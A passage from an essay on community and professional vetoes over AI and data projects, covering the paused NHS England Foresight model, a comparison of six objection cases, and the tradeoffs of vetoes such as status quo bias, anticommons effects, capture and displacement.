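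England's general practitioners (GPs) learned from publicity about Foresight that it used records they had supplied for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners asked NHS England to stop processing the data and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. By early June NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer investigated, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

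Doctors could get this quickly because they control patient records that NHS England needs. Under UK law, each GP practice is the "data controller" for its patients' records, so it decides how to share them and is responsible for the consequences. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP, 2025) based its objection on this responsibility and on patients' trust. It did not object to medical AI as such.

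Doctors were also meant to have a say before such a project began. medConfidential, which campaigns for medical privacy, points out in its complaint *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) that NHS England had promised that a group including GPs' representatives would review every project that used GP data. Minutes show that this group discussed the wider Covid research programme in 2020 and 2021. Foresight started in 2023, and medConfidential found no record that the group had considered it. The charity Health Data Research UK (HDR UK) had approved it through a separate process.

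NHS England's case study reports that members of the public helped to approve and shape the research as part of that process. A few patients had therefore agreed to it on behalf of 57 million, and the refusal came from doctors. Patients could keep their records out by registering an objection with their GP, but a separate national opt-out didn't apply because officials had exempted pandemic work.

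The doctors' complaint about one model also exposed a weakness in how NHS England approved many other projects. After the pause, NHS England ended the separate approval process and sent HDR UK's pending projects to its independent advisory group, which at first declined to support most of them.

Foresight was still on hold in August 2026, when its researchers published a preprint. According to the preprint, as quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the researchers had trained several versions of the model before losing access, including one on the full dataset, but hadn't taken any results out of the secure servers. The doctors had objected too late to prevent training, but they could still stop the model from being used because NHS England hosted the only copies.

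medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) adds that nobody has submitted Foresight for the approval it missed. The group is openly hostile to HDR UK, and by its own account the Information Commissioner accepted that Foresight was a Covid project and that NHS England, rather than the charity, was responsible for the data. The regulator's view makes the case look more like a failure to consult than a misuse of records by outsiders.

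Doctors may find it harder to object next time. The same group reports that in 2026 the government authorised wider use of the GP data collected during the pandemic, so a future model might not need to relate to Covid. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) describes a proposal to shift control over patient records from clinicians to politicians. If that happens, GPs will lose the legal responsibility that gave their objection force.

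Patients are now trying to use the same power while they still have it. In *NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform* (2026), Just Treatment asks doctors to withhold records from a data platform that Palantir, a US company, supplies to NHS England. Some patients are opting out on their own, and the government acknowledges that distrust is driving them to do so in TNW's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out of data sharing*. Enough refusals could make NHS data less representative and give ministers a reason to reconsider the contract.

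### Comparing the routes

| Case | Who objected | When | Their power | Who could override them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Benefit recipients and advocates | During development | Advice | The city's executive | The city removed some variables, ran a pilot and stopped after finding bias |
| German works councils | Employees' elected representatives | Before or during use | A legal right to agree or refuse | A conciliation board | Employers must wait, and usually accept limits |
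| HeLa genome | The Lacks family | After publication | Two of six seats on an advisory group | The NIH director | Scientists must apply for access |
| St Paul and Ramsey County | Parents and community groups | After signing, before use | Public pressure | The three public bodies | The partners dissolved the agreement |
| SyRI | Civil rights organisations | During use | A lawsuit | A higher court, or parliament through a new law | The court halted it; parliament later passed a broader data-sharing law |
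| Foresight | Doctors' organisations | After training | Legal responsibility for the records | NHS England, or ministers through new rules | On hold since June 2025 |

Only the works councils had a full veto, and it covers only one kind of harm. The SyRI judgment was also binding, but the organisations that sued had to persuade judges first. In the other cases, officials could have gone ahead but stopped because they feared a scandal or needed something from the objectors.

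People often won on narrower grounds than the ones they cared about most. Amsterdam's claimants objected to being scored at all, but the city stopped because the scores were biased. SyRI's opponents thought the state was treating poor neighbourhoods as suspects, but the court ruled mainly on secrecy and safeguards. England's doctors won a pause over how NHS England had approved Foresight. Such projects could return with a less biased model, a more open law or the missing approval without anyone addressing the original objections.

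Timing also seems to matter. In St Paul the partners could drop their plan with little loss, while the HeLa researchers could only withdraw a genome that others might already have copied. Foresight is a partial exception because NHS England had kept both the data and the model on its own servers.

Claimants at the invented agency could campaign or sue, but they have less leverage than GPs because the agency doesn't depend on them for anything. The German model would suit them better. A law could require the agency to get agreement from a claimants' council before it scores anyone, to pay for the council's expert and to send disputes to a neutral board. The lawyers for Philadelphia's residents made a similar proposal in 1971, for something like labour law to cover people who depend on public programmes.

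### The cases nobody hears about

These six cases can't show how often objections succeed, because a project that collapses in public is much more likely to become known than one that carries on. Suppose people object to 100 projects and 10 of them stop. If journalists report 8 of those 10 but only 4 of the 90 that continue, objections will have succeeded in two-thirds of the reported disputes but only 10% of all of them.

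A count of cancelled projects would miss some successful vetoes. A German employer who expects the works council to refuse a system may never propose it. Te Hiku Media turned down companies before they had built anything with its recordings, so there was no project to stop.

The cases also come from places where outsiders could find out what was happening. Five of the six involve public bodies, which answer to voters and often have to release records on request. Two are Dutch, partly because earlier scandals had made journalists and politicians there alert to fraud algorithms. Amsterdam was unusually open even for a public body. Lighthouse Reports had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere, but the city handed it over immediately. Private companies seldom have to disclose objections or how they responded to them.

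The cases can show that a route has worked at least once and how officials got around it or might do so, but not which route works best. The Lacks family succeeded with two advisory seats, but the family was also famous. The Participation Council, which had a similar power to advise, failed to stop Smart Check in 2022.

A public record of objections would allow a fairer comparison. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register already lists the city's models, including ones it has abandoned. The entry for Smart Check includes the model's purpose, its 15 data points and the names of its impact assessments, but not the Participation Council's advice to stop it.

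## When does a veto do more harm than good?

Some refusals leave people with a worse system than the one they refused, and others burden people who had no say. Even a complete record of objections would show only which projects stopped, not whether anyone was better off afterwards.

### Keeping a worse system

When a community stops a new system, the old one usually stays in use. While Amsterdam was developing Smart Check, its welfare fraud model, it also tested its caseworkers for bias. The Pulitzer Center reported that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. When the city dropped the model, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision".

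His complaint is about status quo bias, the tendency to judge the harms of a change more severely than the harms of leaving things alone. A badly worded veto can build this bias into the rules. At the invented benefits agency, the claimants' council can refuse a model if one group's wrongful-flag rate is more than 1.5 times another's. Suppose each group has 1,000 honest applicants:

| Who screens | Group A wrongly flagged | Group B wrongly flagged | Ratio | Total |
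|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 300 (30%) | 200 (20%) | 1.5 | 500 |
| Model | 160 (16%) | 80 (8%) | 2 | 240 |

The council could refuse the model even though the model treats honest applicants in both groups better than current practice does. If it did, 260 more people would wait for their money. A better rule would compare the model with current practice and let the council demand changes to either.

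Anke van der Vliet, of Amsterdam's Participation Council, said the council had always called the existing system discriminatory too. This is a fair reply, because people who oppose a model don't have to defend what it would replace. The city has been slower to deal with its caseworkers than with its model. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

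It is also unclear whether the model Amsterdam abandoned was better than its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports found that the first version of Smart Check was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were. The corrected version looked fairer than the caseworkers in tests, then developed new biases in the pilot. But the city measured its caseworkers' bias only because it was building a model to replace them. If claimants had vetoed the project before any testing, the city might never have discovered the caseworkers' bias.

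### Systems that fail the people who refused

With too little data, a model mistakes chance patterns for real ones, as Kasy (2026) explains in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*. He cites an estimate for language models in which the part of the error that comes from limited data is proportional to:

1 ÷ (amount of data)^0.28

If a group that supplied 2% of the data withdraws, this part of the error rises by only about 0.6%, so the developer may barely notice. But the model may have lost most of its examples of that group, and cutting a model's data to a tenth would nearly double this part of the error. The formula describes performance on text in general, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect on one group. Still, if the system is used anyway, the people who refused are likely to suffer most of the harm.

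If a community vetoes the use of its data, the harm from lower accuracy depends on what the system does. If a hospital's transcription software mishears queer or Māori patients, whom speech datasets already represent badly, they may get worse care. Queer people lose nothing if software that guesses sexuality fails to recognise them. But poor accuracy doesn't reliably protect a group, since a face-recognition program that confuses its members can send the police to the wrong person.

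Te Hiku Media has its own recordings and engineers, but most groups don't. Those groups would do better with a veto over deployment as well as data. A developer who trained a system without their data then couldn't use it on them until it worked for them. A group that can withhold its data but can't stop deployment should think carefully before withholding it.

### When everyone can refuse

In Moscow in the 1990s, many shops stood empty while street kiosks in front of them were full of goods. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (Heller, 1998) attributes this to the way property rights were divided. People tend to overuse a commons because many may use it and nobody can exclude the others. In an anticommons, the resource goes to waste because many people can exclude the others and nobody can use it without their agreement.

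Community vetoes could have the same effect on AI projects. If each of *k* groups independently refuses a project with probability *q*, then:

chance that the project survives = (1 − q)^k

With ten groups that each refuse 10% of projects, only 35% survive. For 90% to survive, each group could refuse only about 1%.

But groups rarely decide independently. They read the same news, and a dangerous project may alarm all of them. Suppose one project in ten is alarming, and each group refuses 82% of the alarming projects and 2% of the rest. Each group still refuses 10% overall, but far more projects go ahead than if the groups decided independently, and the vetoes stop nearly all the alarming ones.

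| How ten groups' refusals are related | Projects that survive |
|---|---|
| All refuse the same projects | 90% |
| They mostly refuse the same alarming projects | 74% |
| Each decides independently | 35% |
| No two ever refuse the same project | 0% |

The last row is an extreme case, but conflicting interests make outcomes like it more likely. If group A refuses any model with unequal wrongful-flag rates, and group B refuses any change that flags more of its own members, the agency may have no model that both groups accept.

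Biomedical research provides some evidence on how often this happens. In 1998, Heller and the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg warned that too many patents could block new medicines. *Noncompliance, Nonenforcement, Nonproblem?* (Eisenberg, 2008) reviewed the studies testing this idea. In a survey of 414 academic researchers in heavily patented fields, only about 1% had changed or significantly delayed their plans because of patents, and none had abandoned a line of research.

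This is less reassuring than it sounds, because many researchers didn't know about the patents or ignored them, and the owners seldom found it worthwhile to sue. Surveys of working scientists can also miss projects that nobody started. Patent lawyers at biotechnology firms said too many patents could be a "show stopper" if noticed early enough.

Researchers had more trouble getting physical materials, which they couldn't take without permission. In the same survey, 19% said their most recent request had been refused. Cohen and Walsh (2008), in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, conclude that scientists exclude each other mainly by keeping secrets and withholding materials. A licence on photographs that anyone can download works like a patent, while Te Hiku's private archive is more like a laboratory's materials. So a veto that developers can ignore will seldom block a useful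 project, but it won't protect many people either.

Eisenberg attributes the difference to what she calls the burden of inertia, meaning who has to act first. A patent owner has to find and pursue the people using the invention, whereas someone who wants materials has to ask for them and wait. Anyone designing a veto faces the same choice. If silence counts as refusal, one unanswered email can stop a project, but if it counts as agreement after 60 days, a group that never saw the request can lose its chance to object. For a public service, agreement after 60 days seems reasonable if the agency can show that the group received the request, but for the release of private recordings, silence should count as refusal.

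Permissions are also expensive to collect. Patently-O's *Copyright Thicket and President Trump's AI Training Data Solution* (2025) warns that AI developers could need millions of them, often from owners who are hard to trace because copyrights last for generations and are transferred without record. ProMarket's *content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that separate deals favour wealthy firms. A large company can pay lawyers to negotiate with ten communities, but a non-profit building a tool for one community may not be able to afford a lawyer.

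Groups could reduce these problems by deciding together. If a joint panel could stop a project only when at least three of the ten groups objected, 93% of projects would survive, assuming each group still refused independently 10% of the time. But a single group facing grave harm could then lose the vote. It would be safer for each group to keep a veto over its own records and leave shared systems to the panel. Ostrom found similar nested layers in large, long-lived commons, and Garrido-Merchán applies the idea to AI.

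### Selling or misusing a veto

Sahoo and colleagues propose vetoes over military AI but admit that hostile actors could capture the vetoes. A developer might buy a group's consent, or a rival company might pay for its refusal. Either deal becomes more attractive when many groups hold vetoes. If a project is worth £1 million to its developer and nine of ten groups have agreed for free, the tenth could demand almost the whole £1 million.

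Groups can have good reasons to sell consent, and payment may be what they wanted. But the sale is a problem when the people who get the money aren't the people who are harmed. Suppose the claimants' council accepts £200,000 for its advice centre in return for not vetoing a model that wrongly delays 500 people's payments. That is £400 per person, but none of the 500 receives it.

Leaders can also use a veto against their own members. A religious council might block a mental-health chatbot for the whole community because it tells gay teenagers that nothing is wrong with them. The veto would protect values most members share, but the teenagers would lose help they might not find elsewhere.

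Captured regulators and advisory boards do damage too, so the risk of capture isn't a reason to reject only vetoes. But safeguards matter more for a veto, because a developer can ignore bad advice but can't override a veto on its own. The council should publish any payments it receives, and people who benefit from a deal shouldn't vote on it. A group's veto should also apply only to what its members hold in common, such as an archive. It shouldn't stop a member from using a service or sharing her own data.

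### Moving the project elsewhere

A refusal may have little effect on a general-purpose model. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that any one work adds almost nothing to a collection of trillions of words. He notes that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to produce as much text as Meta used to train its Llama 3 model. If the newspaper refused, Meta could train on other text.

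Refusing one developer can make things worse if a less careful one takes over. Suppose a project would harm 100 people, and if its developer withdraws, there is a 70% chance that a replacement harms 150. The expected harm after the refusal is 0.7 × 150, or 105 people. Refusing would reduce the expected harm only if the chance of a replacement were below 100 ÷ 150, or about 67%. Neither the community nor the developer is likely to know that chance precisely, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate it.

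Displacement, where another organization does what the veto stopped, is a much bigger problem for vetoes over training than for vetoes over deployment. If a community stops one company from training on its text, another company can usually find similar text to train on. But a country may have only one agency that pays a particular benefit. If claimants stop that agency from scoring them, no other agency can score them and delay their payments.

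People may also refuse because they don't want to take part in something harmful, even if it will go ahead without them. This is a good reason to withhold their own records, though not to stop other people from contributing theirs.

### Who owns the system?

Some critics think arguments about vetoes distract from the question of who owns AI. Kasy, an economist, reasons roughly as follows:

1. An AI system pursues some measurable objective, such as profit or the number of irregular claims found.
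2. People have conflicting interests, so they disagree about what the objective should be.
3. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective.
4. So the people affected need democratic control over these inputs.

A veto gives people very little of this control. The claimants' council can stop a model that searches for overpayments, but it can't make the agency build one that searches for underpayments. According to the economist David Autor's (2026) review of Kasy's book, Kasy wants more than the "mere consulting role" of participatory design and suggests panels of randomly chosen citizens and votes that people can delegate to someone they trust. Autor finds Kasy's diagnosis persuasive but expects many readers to scoff at the remedy, given the state of Western democracies. *Participatory AI* likewise calls for society to govern AI as it governs public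 utilities, and for workers and communities to own the tools they use.

Welfare recipients might, however, need a veto just as much when the system is publicly owned. Amsterdam's own staff built Smart Check for a city government that residents elect, and the city still overruled the claimants' council. Welfare recipients are a small minority of voters, so an elected owner can disregard them almost as easily as a private one can.

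Regulation can protect people who have no council and have never heard of the system that scores them. In May 2026 the Netherlands' State Commission against Discrimination and Racism urged the government to stop profiling citizens with large-scale data analysis to detect fraud and crime, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). A national halt would cover every city. But the commission can only advise, and the government it advises wants to find fraud.

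Laws on participation can be weak too. Maas and Moreno Inglés point out that the EU's AI Act suggests that organisations using high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders" where appropriate, which leaves the choice to them. They compare these stakeholders to the subjects of a benevolent dictator, who may treat them well but can stop at any time. They want the law to require an independent person on each project to advise on whom to include and check what developers do with the answers.

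Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, doubt that even mandatory participation would be enough. They analysed 22 documents about three US cases: a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Detroit's Project Green Light surveillance programme, and an Oakland law giving residents a say over police surveillance technology. They argue that agencies count participation that is easy to record, such as attendance and coded comments, while demands not to deploy a system at all go unrecorded. Detroit fully documented its participation process but changed nothing. Oakland did better, but its law had an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the campaigners behind the law immediately recognised as a loophole.

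The ownership critique is right that a veto leaves most power where it was. But changing who owns a country's data and computers could take decades, and a claimant whose payment is late needs protection sooner. A veto is compatible with ownership reform as long as a government doesn't offer it as a substitute.

### Conditions for a defensible veto

A veto is easier to defend if an identifiable group holds it, because its members then know who is refusing on their behalf and outsiders know whom to ask. The harm the veto is meant to prevent should also fall mainly on that group or be hard to reverse. If the harm is spread thinly over everyone and easy to undo, an ordinary democratic decision is fairer.

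A veto can block fewer useful projects if it covers a single dataset or deployment rather than a whole technology. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which draws on work with community organisations in Montréal, proposes giving participants authority at defined points in a project and allowing a system to be paused, revised or retired when someone documents harm. A narrow veto fits this proposal better than a broad one.

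A group that uses its veto should give reasons, so that the developer can fix the problem and members can spot a refusal that somebody has paid for. The developer doesn't have to like the reasons. If the form for recording them lists only technical faults, people who reject the system's whole purpose will have nowhere to say so, and their objection will disappear as Pandey and Saxena describe.

A time limit on a veto makes the group reconsider when the evidence changes, and an appeal to someone independent of both sides can correct mistakes and expose capture. A funded alternative keeps a refusal from returning people to a worse system. The group also needs its own money. Mushkani notes that many participatory projects depend on sustained pay, training and translation.

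These conditions are matters of degree. If a project threatened people's lives, they could reasonably refuse it without waiting for anyone to fund an alternative. But the conditions separate two hypothetical vetoes that might look equally sympathetic. In one, the thirty queer volunteers who feared exposure in the earlier example could block publication of the recordings for two years, subject to an outside panel, while a funded data steward tested developers' software privately. In the other, Amsterdam would have had to obey the Participation Council when it called for an end to Smart Check.

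| Condition | Publishing the queer speech recordings | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable group | Yes: everyone who made a recording | Partly: the council spoke for claimants, but nobody knew who would apply next |
| Concentrated or irreversible harm | Yes: nobody can recall the copies | Partly: applicants bear the needless investigations, but the city can switch the model off |
| Narrow object | Yes: public release of one collection | Yes: one model |
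| Reasons given | Yes: fear of exposure | Yes: citizens' rights, and few fraudulent applications |
| Time limit | Yes: two years | No |
| Appeal | Yes: the outside panel | No |
| Funded alternative | Yes: private testing | No: the biased caseworkers carry on |

The veto over the recordings is justified because, although the seventy volunteers who wanted a public collection have to wait, developers can still find out whether their software works for queer speakers. The veto over Smart Check would have done more harm than good, even though the council may well have been right about the model, because it would have ended the project permanently without addressing the caseworkers' bias.

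Amsterdam could have met the missing conditions by making the refusal last a year, allowing an appeal to an independent tribunal, and spending the project's roughly €500,000 on the existing process instead. That would have paid for seven extra staff for a year, assuming €70,000 each. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the city could have hired people to have more personal contact with residents. Hans de Zwart, the adviser who had recommended ending the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.
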